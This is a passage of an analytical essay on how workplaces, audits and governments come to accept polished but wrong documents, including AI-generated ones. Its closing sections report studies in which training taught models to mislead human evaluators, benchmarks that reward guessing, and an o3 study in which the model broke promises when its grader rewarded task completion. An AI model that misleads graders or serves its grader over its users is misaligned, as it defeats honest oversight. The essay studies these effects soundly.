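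These were drafts, however, and an auditor might have corrected them. Delve agrees that a draft report exists before the auditors independently test the controls, but the two sides disagree about whether any real testing followed. DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions that customers had published and found the same text with a digital signature added. Comparing all the final reports with their drafts would nearly settle the question, especially if the auditors could also produce their notes.

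### What followed, and what remains unproven

Delve at first denied nearly everything. Kaushik later apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some auditors from its network, offering free new audits and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". These steps suggest that Delve saw serious problems with its audits, but they are not an admission of fraud, and a company might take them just to reassure customers.

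The same post alleges that the leak came from an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences. If so, the source had a motive to select the most damaging material. But Kaushik also says the attacker copied Delve's audit tracking spreadsheet, which suggests the spreadsheet was genuine.

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced moves to rival platforms. A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. In May Chio described the allegations as unproven, and as of December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on whether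 the reports were fraudulent.

The affair shouldn't be counted as an AI failure, because the product may have used very little AI. DeepDelver describes it as "practically devoid of any real AI" and says customers clicked through prepared forms and uploaded screenshots by hand. Kaushik disputes this and points to more than 600 automated tests. If DeepDelver is right, templates were enough to meet the demand for documents that looked like compliance. AI mainly helped sell the product, by giving customers a reason to believe that work which normally takes months could take days.

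Both sides agree that Delve's AI answered about 70% of a security questionnaire sent by one of DeepDelver's potential customers. DeepDelver complains that the answers drew on Delve's standard policies, which listed safeguards the company did not have. If so, comparing each answer with the policies would have revealed no errors, because the AI repeated false policies correctly. Checking AI output against its sources is therefore of limited use when the sources themselves are written for show.

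### What the buyers of the reports wanted

DeepDelver also says that when the company showed its finished report to potential customers, quite a few large firms ticked "some internal box" and moved on without looking at it. Others asked for the evidence behind it, such as the results of a penetration test that had never taken place. The company lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work. This is one anonymous account, but it is more believable because DeepDelver makes an admission against their own interest. The company knew that some of its policies were false and adopted them anyway, since nobody had time to rewrite them.

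This is closer to tolerating inaccurate policies than to preferring them, since the company would presumably have taken accurate ones if they had been as easy to get. The firms that filed the report unread are harder to classify, because they may have been busy or may have wanted a document to point to if something went wrong.

Honest work can be more profitable even if only a minority of customers check it closely. Suppose a thorough audit costs a company $30,000 more in fees and staff time than a superficial one, and the company is negotiating with ten customers, each worth $20,000 in profit. If all ten only need a report for their files, the superficial audit is more profitable. If two of them ask for the evidence and walk away without it, the company saves $30,000 on the audit but loses $40,000 in profit. A supplier's choice of audit therefore depends less on whether the average buyer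 reads the report than on whether the supplier can predict which buyers will.

One company in the leak had written its own detailed description of its security, which DeepDelver thought mostly accurate. Its audit report had the same tests and conclusions as everybody else's, and its additional safeguards went untested. A customer who read only the auditor's conclusions could not have distinguished this company from one that had accepted every default. This is Spence's signalling problem again. Companies that do the work have less reason to continue if auditors give them no credit for it.

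The fact that customers left Delve after the accusations is weak evidence that they wanted accuracy. A company that cared only about appearances would also have left, because Delve's reports had lost their credibility. Better evidence would be what the customers bought next, and whether they asked the new auditor how it would test their controls.

In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a typical public reaction, Delve customer Scape assured readers that its security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true. Deloitte similarly assured readers that its findings still held without their citations. Both companies had offered documentation as a reason for confidence, and readers then had to take their word that the controls or findings were sound without it.

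### False references where the law asks for proof

Official documents allow a closer test of the theory because we can look up which rule applied and check whether the false material appeared where that rule required evidence.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions for grants under its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to require every project to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body functions. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the funding notices supported this idea with seven references. Two of the articles did not exist. Three more had real authors, but the journals named had never published them. Those authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but these did not support the department's claims. One, cited on the sexual decisions of adolescents, was about infection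 rates among adults with several partners.

Congress reserved 75% of the programme's money for repeating projects "proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and the other 25% for developing and testing new ones. The department required body literacy in both parts, even though it conceded in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". For three-quarters of the money, it therefore needed proof that body literacy worked, and the false references appeared where a reader would look for that proof.

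Crosscheck infers that the references appeared because the agency needed research that did not exist. But a legal demand for evidence could also produce false references without anyone meaning to deceive. Someone might ask a language model for studies of a new idea, and if few exist, the model may invent plausible ones. Knowing who added the references, and whether anyone in the department looked them up, would help distinguish these explanations.

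AI's role here is inferred from the kind of errors found. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but that comment is not a finding that anyone used AI.

On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling. The false references were only one of the policy's problems. According to Education Week (2026), Cooper wrote that the administration was entitled to its own views on teen pregnancy, but could not impose grant conditions that Congress had not intended. He also considered the new criteria unexplained and likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for unreasonable agency decisions. The policy might have been blocked even with seven accurate references, so the injunction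 is weak evidence of the consequences of inventing sources.

The case is better evidence about who checks references. The plaintiffs were two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sexuality education organization, and one of their lawyers looked up every reference. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour worried that a judge might mistake an AI-written record for a thorough one, but here an opponent checked the references for the judge. Edelman's findings suggest that this protection is weaker for people with less clout, who may not be able to pay a lawyer to do this.

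### Where no rule demanded proof

False references have also appeared in documents that had no such legal test to meet. In 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list included sources that did not exist. A government's proposals can be debated without a list of academic papers. The references seem to have been included because people expect them in a serious policy document, which is closer to Meyer and Rowan's myths than to a legal requirement. The mistake was especially embarrassing in a policy about AI, and it delayed proposals that may have been reasonable.

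In an earlier case from American health policy, *The Washington Post* found unverifiable references in the "MAHA Report", the White House's broad assessment of children's health, in 2025, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a reposted news story. The assessment was supposed to describe the evidence, so its references mattered more than those in a policy proposal. But no grant depended on them the way the pregnancy programme's money depended on proof of effectiveness.

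Fabricated evidence can also be aimed at a reader who is sure to examine it. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports that a board hearing an American contractor's appeal over payment found that the contractor may have used AI to falsify financial records. A contractor claiming money has to prove that the government owes it, so the rules required evidence on the very matter these records addressed.

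If the records were false, somebody probably made them to deceive, unlike a careless footnote, and they had to look right under scrutiny from an opponent with money at stake. People forged invoices long before AI, but producing a consistent set of them no longer takes much skill. A legal expert told Robles that the government is "fully unprepared for how bad" this kind of fraud will get. The board did notice a problem in this case, but we can infer little from one case about how many forgeries get through.

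So the false material appeared where a rule required evidence in the pregnancy programme and the payment dispute, but convention alone seems to explain it in South Africa. This supports the idea that legal requirements attract documents produced for show, but only modestly, because, as with the consulting reports, we know only about documents that somebody contested or happened to check. Under the theory, neglect should be greatest in routine filings that no one opposes, which are also the least likely to make the news. A fairer test would take documents from a single agency, some legally required to include evidence and some not, and check the references in both.

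### Does AI governance consist of paperwork?

Rules meant to control AI also lead organizations to produce documents. Organizations that use AI in lending, hiring or medicine increasingly write risk assessments, adopt ethical principles and set up committees. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that this activity can do harm, and that an organization under growing regulatory pressure may look better governed while losing control of its AI systems.

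Frimpong distinguishes governance formalisation, which consists of visible committees, policies and roles, from governance control, which is the ability to change or stop what a system does. The paper proposes four ways for the two to move apart:

- Responsibility fragments. When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the technology, compliance, legal and data teams each oversee part of the system, and nobody clearly has the authority to act on the whole.
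- Some governance is symbolic, such as an advisory committee that cannot veto anything.
- Control moves to suppliers, who can update a model in ways that the organization using it may not see, although regulators still hold that organization accountable.
- Authority becomes paralysed, as more procedures slow down the process of raising a problem and acting on it.

Frimpong's account goes further than Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, in which the formal structure protects the work by leaving it alone, because here the structure interferes with the work. If a lending system starts rejecting good applicants, a manager who once could have switched it off might now need approval from three departments and a reply from the supplier, while every document about the system is in order.

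So far this is only a hypothesis. Frimpong built it from existing theory, did not test it, and describes the propositions as exploratory. Even without regulation, companies would lose some control by buying AI from suppliers, which they do because building their own is expensive. Organizations with the most complicated AI probably also face the most rules, so a survey might find that heavily regulated firms had less control even if the rules had helped them keep it.

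A direct test would be to time how long organizations take to stop a particular AI system in a drill, before and after a new rule takes effect, and compare them with similar organizations the rule doesn't cover. If the hypothesis is right, the regulated organizations should become slower as their paperwork grows. A policy that gave one named person the power to stop the system might well make them faster.

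The main reply to the pessimists is that a formal requirement can create a job, and the person who does it may take it seriously. The best evidence comes from the field that Edelman studied. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which equal-opportunity measures increased diversity among managers. Training managers about bias did little. Measures that made somebody responsible for results, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, had the broadest effects, although critics had thought some of these were just for show.

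Rules that seem to require only paperwork could also help companies find real problems with their use of AI. If a company must list all its AI systems, somebody has to find out what they are, and may discover that the sales team has been pasting customers' medical details into a chatbot. The company loses this benefit if it lets a language model draft the list from a template. The benefit depends on the document being hard to write without doing the work, or on having a reader who will ask about it.

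Delve's critics give an example of that second condition. DeepDelver's company had its certificate but started fixing its security only when potential customers asked to see the tests. It began doing the work by hand, later with an outside security adviser Delve found, but it was too late to save some of the deals.

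## Can colleagues and managers tell polished AI work from correct work?

Colleagues and managers are the main readers of what an organization writes. Most of it never reaches a customer who asks to see the tests or an opposing lawyer who looks up the references. Organizations can therefore reward polish over accuracy only if colleagues and managers miss errors or don't think less of whoever made them.

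A reviewer might approve a wrong report for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A reviewer who can't detect the error needs better evidence or better tools. One who could find it but isn't paid to look needs time, or a larger share of the losses the error causes. One who sees the error but lets it pass to stay on good terms with the report's author needs to be able to object safely.

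### What the workslop survey found

Workslop is AI-made work that looks finished but does not advance the task. The term comes from an August and September 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers by Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells workplace coaching. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that the questionnaire defined such work without naming it, so respondents were not reacting to an insulting word.

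According to Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (2025), 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month. These recipients estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work. If everyone else received none, the share across all respondents would be about 6%. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance.

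Recipients also thought less of the people who sent it. About half considered the sender less creative, capable and reliable than before, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy, and 37% as less intelligent. About a third were less willing to work with the sender again. This is evidence against the idea that organizations reward polish, because people whose colleagues consider them less capable and intelligent will find it harder to get onto good projects, even if their work looks polished.

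But the penalty applies only to work that recipients recognized as workslop. Someone who believed a wrong figure in a polished report would have said in the survey that they had received no workslop, and may even have admired the sender. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) suggests that this is common, since readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their written messages despite the wide use of AI. It adds that people largely cannot tell AI-generated text from human writing.

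A firm can also reward workslop that fooled nobody who read it, because the recipients' low opinion of the sender may not reach the sender's manager. Only 34% of recipients told a teammate or manager about the workslop they received. Many of the others presumably fixed it themselves, and a manager who counts finished reports would then credit the sender with one and never see the two hours the recipient lost.

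### How the $9 million estimate works

The survey's most quoted figure is that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees more than $9 million a year. The researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month from the time recipients said they had lost and the salaries they reported. They then assumed that 41% of the company's employees receive workslop, which gives a total of 4,100 × $186 × 12, or about $9.15 million. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* describes the $186 as a cost "per employee", but the total is correct only if it is a cost per recipient. The average across all employees is about $76 a month.

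Most of this cost might have arisen without AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told Jacobs in *Stop the workslop* that each instance takes about 20 minutes longer to address than if the sender hadn't used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes would reduce the estimate to about $1.6 million, which still leaves out the time the sender saved. If AI saved the sender an hour, the company gained 40 minutes overall, although the recipient lost 20 and had reason to be annoyed.

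The survey cannot show how good the work was, because nobody examined the documents. Respondents estimated their own lost time, judged the quality of the work and often had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. Someone who dislikes AI may label a memo workslop when it is only dull. People also wrote bad memos before 2022, and without an earlier survey it is hard to say how much worse the work has become.

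Answers about sending workslop seem especially sensitive to how the question is worded. In the original survey, 18% of those who used AI at work admitted to sending AI-generated content that was unhelpful or low-quality. In *Workslop*, a later representative survey of 962 American desk workers, 52.7% reported sending at least some. People may have become more careless or more honest, but asking whether they sent "some amount" will also include many who did it once.

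BetterUp has a commercial interest in these findings. Its page presents the figures next to a pitch for its coaching platform, and the *Harvard Business Review* article recommends the mindsets that the company's research promotes. That is a reason to treat the dollar figure as advertising as well as research. It is less reason to doubt that many people have received this kind of work, since 38% of respondents to the later survey said colleagues had sent it to them.

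The later survey is more useful on causes, though it found only correlations. People were more likely to send workslop if they trusted AI highly, had little say over how they used it, worked for organizations that encouraged its use, or didn't feel safe speaking up at work. The link with trust suggests that many senders thought the work was good and weren't knowingly passing off rubbish. The link with encouragement is what one would expect if employers reward AI use without measuring whether it helps.

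### What readers do when they know about the AI

Readers might check documents more carefully if they knew AI had helped write them, but they also think less of people who disclose their use of AI. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which disclosure lowered trust in the sender, because recipients took the use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Harvard Business Review describes similar research in which engineers were rated less competent if they were said to have used AI to write a piece of code, with a larger penalty for women.

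This penalty has little to do with accuracy, since it falls on careful and careless users alike. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), one participant found an author's judgement hard to trust because it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". Another thought a text was well written until learning that it came from an AI, then felt it "lacked a soul". A note naming who had checked the sources might satisfy the first reader, but it wouldn't address the second reader's objection.

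An employee who checks everything and admits to using AI can end up with a worse reputation than one who checks nothing and doesn't disclose it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, point out that recipients need the same information that senders are penalized for giving. An employer could reduce the problem by asking all staff to record what they checked, whether or not they used AI.

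The same study surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees, about half of whom rated the qualities they wanted in an AI system. Respondents wanted AI to show its sources and admit uncertainty. Of their explanations for valuing such qualities, 71.7% were about judging the output and catching errors. This is evidence that office workers want work they can check, although it comes from one company that sells AI, and people may value checking more in a survey than in their daily work.

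### A better-written wrong answer

A 2023 trial with the Boston Consulting Group is the clearest example of polish and accuracy moving in opposite directions. A team led by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua recruited 758 of the firm's consultants and gave some of them GPT-4, which made them faster and better at tasks that suited it. The team also designed a task that GPT-4 was meant to fail, in which consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheets seemed to give a complete answer, but details in the interview notes changed it.

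About 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who had AI and a short introduction to using it. Graders separately rated how coherent the written recommendations were, and they gave higher ratings to consultants who had used AI, even when the recommendation was wrong.

The coherence ratings don't show that the graders were fooled, because consultants from the firm marked correctness separately. But the team had written the problem and knew the answer. A manager who receives one report on a real company has no answer key, and may have to judge the recommendation largely by how well it is argued. In this trial, a manager who judged this way would have given better marks to the group that was wrong more often. Developers who use human graders to train AI models can have the same problem.

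Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the wrong answers than they might seem, because the firm recognized good performance and reported it to the committee that oversees consultants' careers, and participants said in interviews that this mattered to them. But the figures are out of date, because today's models would probably pick up what was in the interview notes. The trial can't show how often they produce a persuasive wrong answer now.

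### Errors that experts miss

Most of the recent experiments on whether professionals catch AI errors come from medicine, where researchers can plant a mistake and know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

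The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so the gap of nearly 12 points includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of useful help. The trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI at all. But evidently neither training nor the freedom to ignore the suggestions fully protected them from bad advice.

Experience helps people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced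 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These radiologists saw only a category, with no fluent paragraph defending it. Good prose seems likely to make people defer even more, but the review calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. The closest evidence comes from another medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which reports that explaining an AI system's decision does not consistently reduce deference and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A citation is also a kind of reason and may have the same effect on readers who don't check it, but it is potentially more useful than an explanation because readers who do check it can find out if it is false.

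However, human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the larger result. A doctor who doubts the record can compare it with the patient's other notes.

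An omission is harder to catch than an invention because nothing on the page looks wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but has to repeat the research to discover that the draft left out a controlling precedent. A real case that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one but easier than an omission. A public defender interviewed in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described AI tools that gave a reasonable-sounding account of Missouri law and cited a case that said something else. Somebody has to read the case to find this kind of error, because checking that it exists would not reveal the problem.

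AI reviewers have a similar blind spot. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools check them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Running several systems is therefore a cheap way to help reviewers who can't detect errors themselves. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a tool that raises too many would give those reviewers more to check.

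Specialized citation checkers can raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, since superseded, found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%. That implies roughly 120 false alarms for every 84 errors found. A law firm might accept that many before filing a brief, since looking up a citation takes little time, but they would be less tolerable for a ten-page internal memo.

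### Errors that reviewers could find

The medical trials leave open whether the physicians lacked the knowledge to spot the errors or didn't look hard enough. A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that inattention was part of the problem. Its 72 physicians also worked through six cases with ChatGPT, this time version 5.1, and three cases again contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw a figure for the model's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice on each case was likely to be, and they scored significantly higher than the others. The lights came from three other AI models and did not give the diagnosis, so at least some physicians could apparently do better once they knew where to be careful.

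Shaw and Nave (2026) tested the effects of pay and time pressure more directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. They could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

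Giving people unlimited time did not make them noticeably more suspicious of the assistant. In the second experiment, 485 participants had either 30 seconds per puzzle or no time limit. When the assistant was wrong, those who consulted it followed its advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The limit did make people worse at the puzzles in general, but the similar rates suggest that employers may not solve the problem just by allowing more time for review.

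In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
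| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the assistant | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. This means many of the people who accepted it without pay could have done better if they had tried harder. Pay and feedback also made people better at solving the puzzles, but wrong advice still hurt their results. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles on their own and only 45.5% when the assistant was wrong, a larger drop than among participants without pay and feedback. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when people are paid for accuracy. With AI advice, a reviewer who would have flagged a doubtful claim as uncertain may approve it instead.

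It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the money, because participants also got feedback after every puzzle, which quickly teaches people that the assistant makes mistakes. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback. The participants were also online recruits with no professional reputation at risk. A partner who signs an audit opinion may check more carefully, or may assume that junior staff already have.

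Workers say they often don't check AI output. University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* cites a global survey in which 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure overstates the problem because it includes people who only asked for a synonym. Invented legal citations are better evidence that people don't check. Any lawyer with access to a database can look up a citation, yet Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 court filings with invented ones, and the number was rising each year. Most of the people who submitted these filings could have caught the error, although those who represented themselves may have lacked access to the commercial databases.

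### Errors that people let pass

The workslop survey has the most direct evidence of people who notice a problem and keep quiet. One finance worker described having to choose whether to rewrite a colleague's work, make him rewrite it, "or just call it good enough". Respondents also said it was difficult to respond diplomatically, particularly to someone of a different rank. This is close to Meyer and Rowan's description of people overlooking anomalies and saving one another's face. In 16% of cases, managers or more senior people sent workslop to their own staff, who have good reason to accept a muddled document from their boss without complaint.

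Silence is weak evidence for this explanation, though, because the two-thirds of recipients who told nobody may have repaired the work, asked the sender privately for a better version or decided that the document didn't matter. Only people who knowingly passed on something wrong would fit the explanation, and the survey didn't count them. The later survey linked feeling unsafe at work to sending workslop, so it doesn't show that fear keeps recipients quiet either.

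The explanations therefore fit different kinds of work. There is good evidence that reviewers often miss AI errors in diagnoses and other expert judgements, even with training and experience. There is some evidence that a warning in the right place helps them. Omissions from legal and scientific documents are an even clearer case of this difficulty. Reviewers can check references and sums without much expertise, and the main problem there seems to be that they don't look. Recipients most often notice that something is wrong in everyday emails and slides. A wish to avoid an awkward conversation is most plausible for this kind of work, but the evidence is also weakest here.

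Few of these reviewers seem to prefer wrong work. A physician who misses a planted error would rather have had the right diagnosis, and an employee who fixes a colleague's report would rather not have had to. Someone who knows about an error and finds it more convenient to leave it in comes closest to preferring wrong work.

A company could find out why errors in AI-drafted reports go unreported by planting a few in a routine report and giving it to four groups of reviewers. The first group would review it as usual, the second would receive a bonus for each error found, and the third would see the faulty passages marked and say whether anything was wrong with them. If the bonus helps, reviewers weren't looking, and if only the markings help, they couldn't find the errors unaided. The fourth group would review as usual but comment anonymously. If they report many more errors than the first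 group, the first group had probably seen the errors too and decided not to mention them.

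## Does the pressure reach the way AI models are trained and chosen?

An office that accepts polished but wrong reports harms itself and the people who rely on those reports. For its choices to change AI systems as well, the developer has to notice which outputs staff accept or reject and whether managers renew the contract, work out what customers want, and train the next model accordingly. The claim that organizations create selection pressure depends on each of these steps.

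Experiments have made models more persuasive without making them more accurate, but it is far less clear that pressure from organizations contributes to this. A developer whose graders were careless could produce such a model even if every customer wanted accuracy. So a model that misleads people isn't in itself evidence that organizations prefer misleading output.

### From the office to the developer

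Some users' approval does reach developers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people submit a question, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that companies use such feedback to evaluate, train and advertise their models, and that it often comes from anonymous, untrained people who spend about a minute on each judgement.

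Office workers' judgements reach AI developers less easily. An analyst who deletes a model's paragraph and writes her own gives more useful feedback than any vote, but the developer may never see it, because suppliers commonly promise business customers not to train on their documents. If she clicks a thumbs-up button instead, she usually does so before anybody has used the answer, and the rating doesn't change when a client finds a false reference in the answer three months later.

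Developers notice whether customers renew their contracts, but they can learn very little from a renewal about why the customer stayed. A bank might renew because the model is accurate, because staff enjoy using it, or because its security department took nine months to approve the supplier and switching would mean repeating the process. The link between renewals and how models are trained is therefore plausible but still mostly unproven. A developer could test it by checking its own records to see whether customers who found errors were more likely to leave than customers who only disliked the model's style, and what the developer changed in response.

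### How preference training can reward persuasion

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that human or automated graders rate highly. In a common version, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Asking people about millions of answers would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

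Reward models typically convert graders' choices between two answers into scores that differ by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of graders who prefer the first answer. If 60% of graders prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer scores 0.41 points higher. If nothing else affected its score, the model trained on these scores would do best by giving the wrong answer every time, even though 40% of graders chose the right one. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the effect but doesn't reverse it. If 60% of graders had spotted the error and chosen the right answer, training would have pushed the model just as hard towards that answer.

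Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but most people would have needed about a quarter of an hour to read it all, so their position was much like that of a busy manager with a long report. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

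The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

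| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more likely to be correct. When a model had been trained on judgements of similar arguments, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

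Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", when the model had made up the statistics. The model's programs also became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test that people write in a hurry. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed people's first test.

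Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more right answers, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the training rewarded, and a developer with an answer key could avoid it, but office documents rarely come with an answer key.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that ordinary training could teach a model to mislead its graders without anyone intending this, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to current models. Developers can now use expert graders, give them more time and have other AI systems look for mistakes. Repeating the study with a current model and reviewers who do the relevant work for a living would be useful, especially as those reviewers also miss many AI errors.

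### Tests that score a guess above "I don't know"

Developers also compare versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, which can favour confident answers even when no human grades them. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep making things up partly because most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and two models can each answer 60 of them correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model always guesses, with a one in four chance of being right each time, and the other answers "I don't know."

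| Scoring rule | Model that guesses (70 right, 30 wrong) | Model that admits ignorance (60 right, none wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| One point for a right answer, nothing otherwise | 70 | 60 |
| The same, minus one point for a wrong answer | 40 | 60 |
| The same, minus three points for a wrong answer | −20 | 60 |

Under the first rule, a developer that wants the highest score will release the model that gives 30 wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *x* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *x*/(1 + *x*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. A test could therefore state its penalty, so that the model can answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

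Kalai and colleagues don't expect adding new tests for false statements to help much alone, because the established tests would still dominate the rankings. They propose changing how the established tests award points. They call this remedy "socio-technical" because it would require the agreement of many people who have built their own comparisons on the existing scores.

Test designers create this pressure. Offices may only pass it on by buying whichever model ranks highest, but they can also add to it. A manager who needs a market forecast by noon may prefer a number to a paragraph explaining that the data can't support one. If she rates the answers accordingly and her ratings reach the developer, they have the same effect as the first scoring rule.

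### Models that follow their grader

A model that tells people what they want to hear may have learned only that certain phrases score well. More worryingly, it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its users or developers want. These two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because developers normally reward the behaviour they want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that contained no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and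 the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version did more or less whatever it had learned the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. Other experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as the type of quotation mark. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or the developer more often in these experiments, although the trend varied between tests. When neither party in the conflict was a grader, the model's choices changed little during training. So the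 training seems to have made o3 more responsive to graders in particular.

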